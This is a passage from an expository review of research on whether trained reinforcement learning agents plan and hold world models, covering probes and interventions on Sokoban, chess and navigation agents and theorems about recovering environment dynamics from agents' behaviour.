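A DRC's architecture is well suited to Sokoban. Its memory has one location for each square of the board, and its filters pass information between neighbouring squares, which is also how boxes move. It therefore only has to learn suitable filters to draw paths. We can't conclude from this that an ordinary recurrent network, whose memory is a single vector, would learn to plan in a kitchen or on a motorway. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

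Changing the number of layers and ticks doesn't answer this objection, because the memory keeps the same shape. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a DRC with nine layers and one tick per step and in one with a single layer and nine ticks, so the repeated ticks are not essential.

Bush and colleagues also trained a network with 24 blocks of convolutional layers and no memory, so it had to construct its plan afresh at every step, in a single pass. The probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the 10th block, and those for the agent's moves up to about the 16th. This suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how to get there. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had a successful plan by the tenth layer. Memory therefore isn't necessary for this kind of planning, but the convolutional layers still preserve the grid.

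In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) moved further from the DRC. Their agent applies a Transformer block repeatedly to the same latent state until another pass barely changes the action probabilities. Attention can connect distant parts of the board directly, although a small convolution still mixes neighbouring ones. In Sokoban, this agent succeeded about twice as often as an ordinary Transformer with 16 times as many parameters. Probes predicted the best future box pushes more accurately after each pass, and in levels that the agent solved, it used more passes when more pushes remained. This is good evidence that a gradually improving plan doesn't depend on the DRC's particular filters. However, a probe for the best pushes is less direct evidence of a plan than a probe for what the agent will actually do.

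Evidence from other games is thinner. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the agent and a long plan soon goes out of date. The probe for the agent's moves over the rest of the episode found little, but a probe limited to the next 16 steps did much better. This would make sense if the agent plans only as far ahead as is useful. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that search for food and avoid predators in a world they can only partly see. This is closer to the generic case, but the behaviour alone doesn't reveal a mechanism.

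The most detailed evidence outside Sokoban comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network is a Transformer that processes the 64 squares as separate entries and chooses a move in a single pass. Using about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves, they looked inside it for the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. A probe identified this move with 92% accuracy.

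They then took the activations for one square from a slightly different position, in which another move was best, and copied them into the network. Doing this for the square where the later move would end had an effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most important unrelated square would have reduced that probability only to about 37%. One attention head often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting that connection alone would have cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 18% or less.

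*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. In some positions the network also represented two alternative lines of play, and disturbing the squares of one line often made it choose the other. This is closer to comparing plans than anything researchers have found in the DRC.

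Leela's policy head learns to match the visit counts of a tree search that knows the rules of chess. Its training signal already contains the results of looking ahead, so Leela's play doesn't show what reward alone can produce. The network also has one entry per square, much like the DRC.

Sandmann and colleagues found that an agent may not act on a correct plan. They applied Leela's policy head to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong, even though signs of look-ahead were still present. The last layers seem to favour safe moves over sacrifices. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

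In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy head chose. Searching one move ahead would have been enough to favor the correct move. The policy head can't use those ratings because it chooses from the current position alone.

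## What researchers have found in trained agents' memories

The evidence for plans in Sokoban agents came from probes that read the agents' memory and from edits that changed their behavior. Many studies of agents' memories provide only one of these kinds of evidence. They report that a network's activations encode beliefs, maps, counts or hidden objects, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers read the activations and what they compared them with.

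### Present, readable and used

Suppose a T-maze agent is halfway down the corridor. Saying that its recurrent state represents the sign could mean that the state contains information about the sign, that a simple probe can read the sign from the state, or that the agent uses that information to choose its turn. Each claim needs a separate test.

The usual measure of whether information is present is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

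$$I(Z;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z,b)}{p(z)\,p(b)}\right]$$

A recurrent state that always reveals the sign carries 1 bit of information about it. A state that allows a correct guess 80% of the time, whichever sign it is, carries 0.28 bits, and a state unrelated to the sign carries none.

A large recurrent network with random weights tends to turn every input history into a different state, so its state contains a lot of information about past inputs even before training. This is why, in experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents with an untrained recurrent layer could repeat a single bit of information after 256 steps. Before crediting training with what a memory contains, researchers need to run the same test on an untrained network with the same architecture.

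A successful probe shows that the information can be read out of the network, but much of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe gets 95% on the sign and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points, and it could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. The survey recommends using the simplest probe that works. It also cites a proof that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. A failed probe doesn't prove that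 the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to read it.

Only an intervention can show that the agent uses the information. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the direction $w$ that a linear probe reads from the activations $z$:

$$\tilde z = z - \frac{z \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If $z = (0.9,\ 0.4)$ and the probe reads the sign from the first number alone, the edited state is $(0,\ 0.4)$. If the agent then turns at random, it probably used that number. If it still turns correctly, the second number may hold a copy of the sign, so an unchanged action doesn't prove that the agent ignored what was removed. The edit can also damage other information stored along the same direction. In a complementary test called activation patching, researchers take the part of the state that the probe reads, copy it from an "Up" episode into a "Down" episode, and see whether the agent now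 turns upward.

### Beliefs in recurrent agents

Lambrechts and colleagues asked whether agents trained only on reward come to track the belief state, which they never receive. They trained recurrent Q-learning agents with five kinds of memory cell, including the LSTM and the GRU, with four training runs for each kind. They knew the environments' probabilities, so they could compute the belief at each step, exactly or approximately, and compare it with the agent's recurrent state.

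To estimate the mutual information, they trained a separate network $F$ that takes a recurrent state and a belief and outputs a number. Some of its input pairs came from the same moment, and others were shuffled. For any such network,

$$I(Z;B) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[F] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{F}\right],$$

with both sides in natural units, which convert to bits on division by $\log 2$. The better $F$ separates real pairs from shuffled ones, the higher this lower bound. $F$ had two hidden layers of 256 units, so the method measures whether information about the belief is present. It doesn't show that a simple probe could read it.

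In the 50-cell T-maze, mutual information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the best return, and the best networks had about 6.5 bits. The maximum is $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$, because a perfect agent visits the 102 environment states equally often.

The relation was weaker elsewhere. The following table covers all five kinds of cell. The rank correlation compares only the order of the values. In Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a summit using noisy readings of its altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

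| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 cells | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 cells | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 cells, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations pool measurements from different stages of training. Both quantities rise during training, which would produce some correlation even if neither depended on the other. Comparing cells at the same stage is more convincing, and in the T-mazes the cells with higher returns generally also had more information about the belief, with the LSTM lagging on both measures.

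Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of mutual information, but that minimum must be below 5 bits. An agent that remembered only the sign and its current observation would act perfectly, and its state would contain about 1.3 bits on average over the 51 steps of an episode. An agent whose state recorded its exact position but not the sign would have to guess at the junction, even though that state would contain $\log_2 51 \approx 5.67$ bits.

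Most of the measured information must therefore concern position. This fits the training objective, since Q-learning trains the network to predict values, which depend on position. A recurrent network needs both the position and the sign to predict values accurately all along the corridor and turn correctly at the end. Together, these make up the full 6.67 bits.

The ordinary T-maze also doesn't test whether a network tracks uncertainty, because the sign and the agent's own moves always determine the environment state. The other environments do test this. When 30% of moves are random, the agent can't be sure how far it has walked. The best policies there had at least 4.5 bits of information. In Mountain Hike with an unknown direction, the return rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

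A better policy produces different histories, which could by itself change the mutual information. To check, Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement for the GRU on histories from policies that mixed in random moves, up to completely random behaviour. The information rose during training in every case. Completely random histories follow the same distribution throughout training, so the rise in that case must come from the network. The more random the histories, the less information the states held about the belief. Part of this drop may come from the histories themselves, because a randomly moving agent visits some cells of the T-maze much more often than others, which leaves less to know about where it is.

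The last experiment added variables that drift at random and have no effect on reward, and gave the agent a noisy observation of each. During training, the GRU's information about the relevant variables rose and its information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the recurrent state still contained more information about them than about the maze. There is more to know about four drifting variables than about a corridor and a sign, so the direction of change is a better guide to the effect of training than the totals are.

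In the T-maze, one of the five cells was an exception. The bistable recurrent cell, which is designed to hold its contents for a long time, did not lose information about irrelevant variables even when there was only one. With four irrelevant variables, it gained no information about the maze and its return stayed low. In Mountain Hike, all five cells followed the general pattern. Lambrechts and colleagues did not edit any recurrent states, so their results show what the states contain but not how the agents use that information.

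### Maps in blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor and could discover walls only by bumping into them. At each step, an LSTM received the coordinates of the goal and the agent's position and heading relative to the start. The agent could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

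In houses they had never visited, these agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counted as zero. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, reached the goal about as often but had an efficiency of 83%. A hand-written program that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it meets had an efficiency of only 46%, even when Wijmans and colleagues gave it the better direction around each wall.

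The blind agents used their memory over long periods. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent state at each step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agents almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving up to about 1,000 observations, during which an agent walks 89 metres on average. A shortened history could also reduce performance because the network was not trained on such states, but agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 observations also did worse than those without a limit.

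A linear probe of the agents' memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, where guessing would give 50%. Ten of the network's 3,072 memory units were enough for 96% accuracy. The agents have no collision sensor, but they can infer a collision when they try to step forward and their position changes less than it should.

To test whether an agent's memory contained a map, the researchers gave that memory to a second agent trained to use such memories. After the first agent had walked from a start to a goal, the second began at the same start with the first agent's final recurrent state. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, and it took shortcuts where the first had followed walls or backtracked. The memory helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start.

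Two controls show how much of the improvement came from the memory. Some newcomers started with an empty memory, and others received a state from an untrained LSTM that had processed the same walk. These two groups did equally well, and newcomers with the trained memory beat both by 13 points of efficiency. The 22-point gap between the newcomer and the original agent therefore overstates what the memory contributed. An untrained network's memory can carry one bit for hundreds of steps, but here it gave the newcomer no usable information about the layout of a house.

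Wijmans and colleagues then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall opposite. The decoder could have learned from other houses that corridors have two sides, so some of what it drew may not come from the agent's memory.

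The memory also left out parts of the agent's path. Another decoder tried to recover where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and its errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves. This could explain some of the newcomer's shortcuts, since a memory without the detour contains only the useful part of the route.

These results are strong evidence that the memory contains spatial information that another network can learn to use. They are weaker evidence that the original agent uses this information as a map, because the new agent and the decoder were each trained to read it. Shortening the history changes the original agent's behaviour, but it removes all older information at once, including any map.

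Wijmans and colleagues did not find conclusive evidence that floor plans can be decoded from the memories of agents with a depth camera, although these agents receive more information than blind agents. They suspect that a camera allows simpler solutions, so training does not have to produce a map. For example, an agent that can see a doorway may have little need to remember where the walls are.

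### Grid-like units

In mammals, grid cells are neurons that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained an LSTM to track a simulated animal's position from its speed and turns. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed similar patterns. The researchers then built the network into a reinforcement learning agent, which used the network's output to reach goals and take shortcuts.

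The network learned these units through supervised training rather than from reward. Its training targets were the simulated activity of place cells, which are brain cells that fire at one location, and head-direction cells. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued that the grids resulted largely from the choice of targets. Most of the thousands of networks they trained learned to track position without developing grids, which appeared only with particular settings for the simulated place cells. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory predicts which settings should produce grids and explains why.

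The dispute matters most to neuroscientists, who want to know whether tracking position is enough to explain why brains have grid cells. It also shows that an artificial network can track position without grid-like units, so their absence would not be evidence that an agent lacks a map. Wijmans and colleagues leave open whether their blind agents have grid-like units.

### Counts in meta-trained agents

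In memory-based meta-learning, each episode presents a new task drawn from a family of tasks. The weights stay fixed during the episode, so the agent has to use its memory to work out the current task. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) chose 14 families for which they could compute the best possible behaviour and compared trained LSTMs' behaviour with it.

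Ten of the families were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives a simple answer after $h$ heads and $t$ tails:

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

The order of the tosses makes no difference. After 20 tosses there are about a million possible sequences but only 21 possible counts, so an ideal memory can merge those sequences into 21 states.

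The other four families were bandit tasks, in which the agent chooses between two slot machines 20 times without knowing in advance how well each pays. When each machine either pays or doesn't, an agent can play optimally by tracking just four numbers, the successes and failures of each machine. It must also weigh choosing the machine that looks better against learning more about the other. The researchers trained the LSTMs to maximise reward on these tasks and to minimise prediction error on the other ten families. In both cases, the LSTMs' behaviour became nearly indistinguishable from optimal.

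Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the LSTMs reach these results by the same kind of computation as the optimal agent. They trained one mapping from an LSTM's states to the optimal agent's counts and another in the opposite direction. For each mapping, they checked how closely the converted states matched the real ones and whether both led to the same outputs.

Converting the LSTM's states into counts worked well in nearly all tasks, and the optimal agent gave almost the same outputs from the converted counts. The opposite conversion sometimes failed, and the LSTM's outputs could be clearly wrong when the researchers replaced its state with one computed from the counts alone. They suspect that the LSTM stores more information than it needs. For example, it may have different states for heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads, although both should lead to the same prediction of 0.6.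 Training doesn't reward the network for merging these states, and because both sequences have the same counts, the counts don't determine which state the conversion should produce.

In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched the counts about as well as those of trained networks. The mappings were networks with three hidden layers, so they could extract the counts from almost any state that recorded the whole history. A good match between states was therefore not evidence of learning, and only the comparison of outputs supports the conclusion. That comparison covers short tasks with known solutions, and Mikulik and colleagues caution that training may not reach the optimum in more complex tasks.

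### Objects that have left the view

In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested a world model called FloWM and found that a probe's design can change its results considerably. FloWM is trained to predict camera frames, with no reward. Its memory is a grid of 33 by 33 cells centred on the agent. The model keeps five copies of the grid, one for standing still and one for movement in each of four directions. Each copy shifts at every step by its own built-in velocity, which lets the model carry a moving object's features along while the object is out of view.

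In the test, six coloured blocks slid around a room. FloWM received 70 frames, then only the agent's actions for the next 70 steps. At each of those later steps, a probe had to predict the exact cell of every block, which a random guess would get right less than 0.1% of the time. One probe was linear, had 1,282 parameters and read one cell at a time. The other was a convolutional network that could read the whole grid and had about 7 million parameters for each colour of block, more than half as many as FloWM itself.

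For blocks that would have been in the camera's view, the two probes found 96% and 97%. For blocks out of view, the linear, single-cell probe found 66% and the convolutional probe 89%. So the memory stores roughly two thirds of the hidden blocks in their own cells, in a form that a linear probe can read. The convolutional probe found about another 23% by combining neighbouring cells or by computing something that the linear probe can't. The experiment can't show which, because the convolutional probe is larger and also reads more cells.

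The higher scores for objects in view are odd, since the model receives no frames during this phase. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute them to FloWM writing its predicted frames back into the cells in view, which can clean up the cells' contents without adding any new observation. They therefore recommend comparing memories on objects out of view.

The built-in velocities also limit what the memory can follow. When blocks could move diagonally or two cells per step, the convolutional probe found 73% of hidden blocks that moved as in training and only about 4% of the others. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new motion and trained new probes, the figure was still only 11% for diagonal blocks and had fallen to 39% for the familiar motion. A simple tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers found 93% of the diagonal blocks, but it had an advantage because it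 received the visible blocks' positions from the simulator, while FloWM had to work from pixels.

### Do agents remember only what is relevant?

Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks focus on the part of the belief that matters for optimal control. The strict claim that reward training yields beliefs about relevant variables only is false, since their own agents still contained information about the irrelevant variables at the end of training. There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that reward training adds information that the network's outputs depend on and often removes some of the other information.

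The weaker version fits the blind agents, which forgot their detours, and most of Lambrechts and colleagues' agents, in which irrelevant information fell. It also fits how reward gradients reach the latent state, as described earlier. But under this version, relevance depends on the training objective. Position in the T-maze is irrelevant to an agent that only has to choose the right action, yet it accounts for most of the information stored by agents trained to predict values.

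Training does not reliably remove irrelevant details from memory because gradients don't actively delete them. This would explain why the meta-trained LSTMs seem to have kept the order of events. The bistable cell did not lose its irrelevant variable at all.

Such leftovers can also affect what an agent does. The clearest case comes from the fully observable games of POPGym Arcade, where old observations influenced the agents' current action values. The researchers measured this by computing the share of each observation $o_t$ in the total influence on the values at step $n$:

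$$\text{share}_t = \frac{\sum_a \left\|\partial Q(z_n, a) / \partial o_t\right\|_1}{\sum_{i \le n} \sum_a \left\|\partial Q(z_n, a) / \partial o_i\right\|_1}$$

In these games, the share should be zero for every observation except the latest, but older observations had a substantial share with all seven kinds of memory. The networks had a connection that bypassed the memory, so they could have learned to do without it. Unfinished training is an unlikely explanation, because the agents the researchers examined most closely had stopped improving and gave similar results across training runs.

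Barez and colleagues note that gradients can highlight inputs to which a network is insensitive, so gradients alone would be weak evidence. The interventions on old observations described earlier support the gradient results for these agents, which remembered irrelevant things and acted on them. The researchers suggest that training agents to predict the next state might prevent this, but they did not test agents with world models.

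Training on reward can also fail to put relevant information into the recurrent state, as the sighted agents' missing maps suggest. Sometimes the state holds most of the information an agent needs even without that training. Wang and colleagues found that a GRU with random recurrent weights kept 89% of the trained GRU's return on POPGym and 92% on simulated robot bodies. In those agents, reward shaped only how the other layers used the memory. But Wang and colleagues also cite earlier agents with untrained recurrent networks that failed on three tasks that required them to count or accumulate evidence.

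## Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

Probes and interventions can show that a particular trained agent predicts its environment. Since 2025, several groups have tried to prove that any agent that does well enough on enough tasks must contain a world model, whatever its architecture and training. What such a proof establishes depends on what "contain" means. Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" loosely, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

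### Three meanings of "contain"

The statement that an agent contains a world model can mean any of the following:

- The agent's behaviour carries enough information for someone else to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$.
- The agent's activations encode those dynamics.
- The agent uses the encoded dynamics to choose its actions.

Suppose an engineer uses a perfect model of a building to compute the best action for every position and goal, stores the answers in a table and deletes the model. A robot that looks up its actions in the table behaves exactly as if it were planning, and an observer who watched enough of its choices could work out the building's dynamics. But at any moment the robot's working memory holds only its position, its goal and one table entry, and it never predicts where an action leads.

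An agent can also encode dynamics without using them to choose actions. Dreamer's prior predicts the next latent codes, but its policy head doesn't take that prediction as input. Deleting the prior after training would leave Dreamer's actions unchanged, although the prior helped to train the policy.

### The premises of the theorem

The best-known result, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues make assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent's competence, but none about its architecture or training.

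The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must observe the full state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out Sokoban because the agent can't undo some pushes.

The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. The simplest goals are to take a given action now, to be in one of a given set of states at the next step, or to reach one of those states eventually. More complex goals chain these in a fixed order or join alternatives with "or", as in "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm". The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

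An agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Under these premises, anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate $\hat p$ of any transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

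$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### Asking the agent to choose

The proof describes a way to compute the estimate. Imagine a robot at a jammed door that opens with probability 0.7 each time the robot pushes it and then falls shut. A researcher who doesn't know this number picks a threshold $k$ and gives the robot the following goal:

- press the left button now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times; or
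- press the right button now, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The buttons only commit the robot to one alternative. The robot can always return to the door and push it again, so its chance of success depends only on the door.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
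| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The researcher raises $k$ from 0 and notes when the robot first presses the left button. A perfect robot switches at $k = 7$, which gives the estimate $7/10 = 0.7$. This estimate matches the true probability exactly only by chance, since the robot would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

An imperfect robot may switch buttons at a different $k$. If its failure rate is 0.5, it can press the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half the better button's. This holds at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ but not at 5 or 8, so the estimate can be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The researcher looks only at the first action, which is informative because the robot is assumed to be competent.

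Ten pushes need a goal of depth 21, because the button takes one sub-goal and each push takes two. At that depth, the formula allows an error of up to 0.145 for the perfect robot. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times the depth. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly like $1/n$. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one would reveal every transition probability to within 0.05, if it kept up that standard on goals of depth 2,001.

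Rare events are an exception. At depth 101, a perfect agent's estimate for a transition with probability 0.001 can be off by 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent need not represent whether the transition ever happens.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had seen 10,000 random steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50. At depth 600 it was still 0.031, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was off by about that much. These agents planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from their experience, so the experiment tests the recovery method but can't show that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

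### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could get one from the choices of such short-sighted agents. An agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step" only has to pick the action most likely to succeed. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

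The agent's choices still give some information. If it pushes the door rather than pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to open it. This ranks the two probabilities but doesn't limit either one on its own. Repeated attempts can provide that limit, because the chance of the door opening seven times in ten depends on how likely it is to open on each attempt.

### Random choices and hidden states

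Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the premises, so the agent may choose at random and may receive only observations instead of the full state. The error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but the failure rate has to be below 0.5. In the door example, the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so a robot that picks its button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate. If a failure rate of 0.5 were allowed, the robot could answer every question that way and reveal nothing.

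Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it looks. The test goals still refer to true environment states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so after pressing a button, the robot can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times and still be optimal. It uses its knowledge only to choose the first action. The theorem might be false if agents were penalized for taking long. If goals referred to observations and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the dynamics.

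Another of Cifuentes's theorems assumes an agent that is competent at a narrower set of goals. The goal in the door example, written out in full, joins 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible sequence of ten outcomes. Cifuentes uses goals that join only two, such as "the door stays shut $r$ times in a row" or "the door opens ten times in a row". The probabilities of these two are $0.3^r$ and $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$. Since $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and $0.3^3 = 0.027$, the robot pursues the first alternative when $r = 2$ and the second when $r = 3$. Only opening probabilities between about 0.70 and 0.76 fit both choices, a narrower range than ten pushes gave before.

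With these goals the error shrinks like $(\log n)/n$, which for a fixed failure rate is faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The proof covers only deterministic policies with a failure rate below 0.5, so it doesn't establish the faster rate for agents that choose at random.

### Agents that are good at only some things

Real agents do well on some goals and very badly on others, but the theorem assumes competence on every goal up to depth $n$. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this objection in *World Models in Pieces*. They consider deterministic policies that choose actions based on the current state and the goal, and prove that any such policy that isn't optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each sub-goal would do only 37% as well as possible on a chain of 100 independent ones,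 and 0.7% as well on a chain of 500.

One good reply is that the proof never uses most of the goals. To recover the door's probability, the researcher needs the agent to be competent only at the goals about that door, one for each threshold. Lu and colleagues build on this and show that competence at goals about one transition guarantees an accurate estimate only of that transition, with an error of order $1/n$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. An agent may therefore have an accurate model of the locked door on its usual route and a wrong model of the cellar.

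The method for finding well-understood transitions accepts a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so the true probability must be known beforehand. This makes the method suitable for audits in a simulator, but not for discovering unknown dynamics. The selection also partly explains the low errors reported for accepted transitions.

The other reply is to use average performance instead of the worst case. In the 20-state experiment, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though every agent failed completely on some goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average performance that also allows random choices. Up to constants, the average error is at most $1/\sqrt n$ plus a multiple of the average shortfall. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so if an agent's average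 shortfall stays constant, its model may always be somewhat wrong.

### Agents trained for one reward

Most agents in the earlier sections trained on a single reward and never received a goal as input. They fall outside the theorem, and their behaviour can reveal far less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much less. They start from complete ignorance, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely, and ask how much one learns from seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for one reward function. The answer is exactly

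$$|\mathcal S| \log_2 |\mathcal A| \ \text{bits},$$

for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

In an environment as large as the T-maze, with 102 states and four actions, an optimal policy for one reward carries 204 bits of information about the environment, or two bits per state. A deterministic policy couldn't carry more, because two bits are just enough to specify which of the four actions the agent takes in a state. The complete dynamics have $102 \times 4 \times 101 = 41{,}208$ free parameters, each of which can take any value in a continuous range, so the policy does not determine almost all of the dynamics.

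Harwood and colleagues also call the goals in the original theorem unnatural. For example, hardly anyone needs a robot that can make a door open at most six times in ten. One reply is that these goals only serve to make the proof work, and that other sets of goals may require the same knowledge. The objection to the theorem's scope remains, because the theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, and training on one reward does not by itself produce such an agent.

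### The case for values alone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at it instead of representing it. The strongest modern form of this view uses action values. An agent that takes the action with the highest $Q$-value doesn't have to predict where that action leads, because accurate values already account for all the future consequences that affect its reward. Such an agent also avoids the errors that build up when an agent runs a learned model forward.

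For one reward, such an agent can do without the dynamics. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal, where the best value of a cell is $\gamma^d$ and $d$ is the distance to the goal. The $Q$-values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant cells the move leads to, which is another example of value equivalence.

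The case weakens once the agent learns values for many goals. For each goal $g$,

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\right].$$

Suppose a slippery step leads to cell X with probability 0.7 and otherwise to cell Y. If a goal makes the bracket 8 in both cells, the step is worth 8 whatever the probability is. If another goal makes the bracket 10 in X and 0 in Y, the step is worth 7, which is only possible if the probability of X is 0.7. Each goal adds one equation about the same unknown probabilities. In a finite environment with randomness, having as many goals as states is enough to determine all the probabilities, provided the goals are suitably different. In a deterministic environment, one goal is enough if no two states tie as they do in the maze.

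Letcher and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that searches for the dynamics most consistent with an agent's $Q$-values. In a grid of four rooms, the algorithm needed only one goal to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed the moves, and 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported. Agents that performed better tended to yield more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

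Their most informative experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm, with an agent trained on only four goals, all about position. The researchers extracted a model from the agent's values and trained new policies entirely inside it. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching specified rotation speeds, which the original agent had never trained to do.

The agent's values therefore contained the arm's dynamics, but the agent chose actions only by comparing $Q$-values. Extracting the model required a separate algorithm, and exploiting it required further training. This is all consistent with the view that the agent's decisions are model-free.

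Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem supports this, within its premises, if it means that a broadly competent agent must learn how its environment works. The theorem doesn't show that designers must build in a model or train the network to predict, because the agent may learn the same information from training on values or rewards.

### From behaviour to activations

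Even if an observer can reconstruct a world model, it does not follow that the agent represents one. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also argue that the activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of the activations.

That inference is not justified. Recovering the dynamics of the 20-state environment means estimating 2,000 transition probabilities, each from the agent's answers to a series of goals. The network computes each answer in a separate run, and its activations in that run only need to determine the result of one comparison. The runs share only the network's weights. The robot with the lookup table meets every premise of the theorem, and its knowledge of the dynamics is spread across the table.

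The size the table would need counts against it. The dynamics of that environment fit into 1,900 numbers, while the number of possible goals grows very rapidly with their depth. A network of limited size that handles goals it never trained on can't have stored each answer separately, so it probably computes many of them from shared knowledge of the dynamics. This argument makes an internal model likely but isn't part of the proof. Reconstruction from behaviour has an advantage over probes because the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the premises, without any training, so it can't have learned the dynamics itself.

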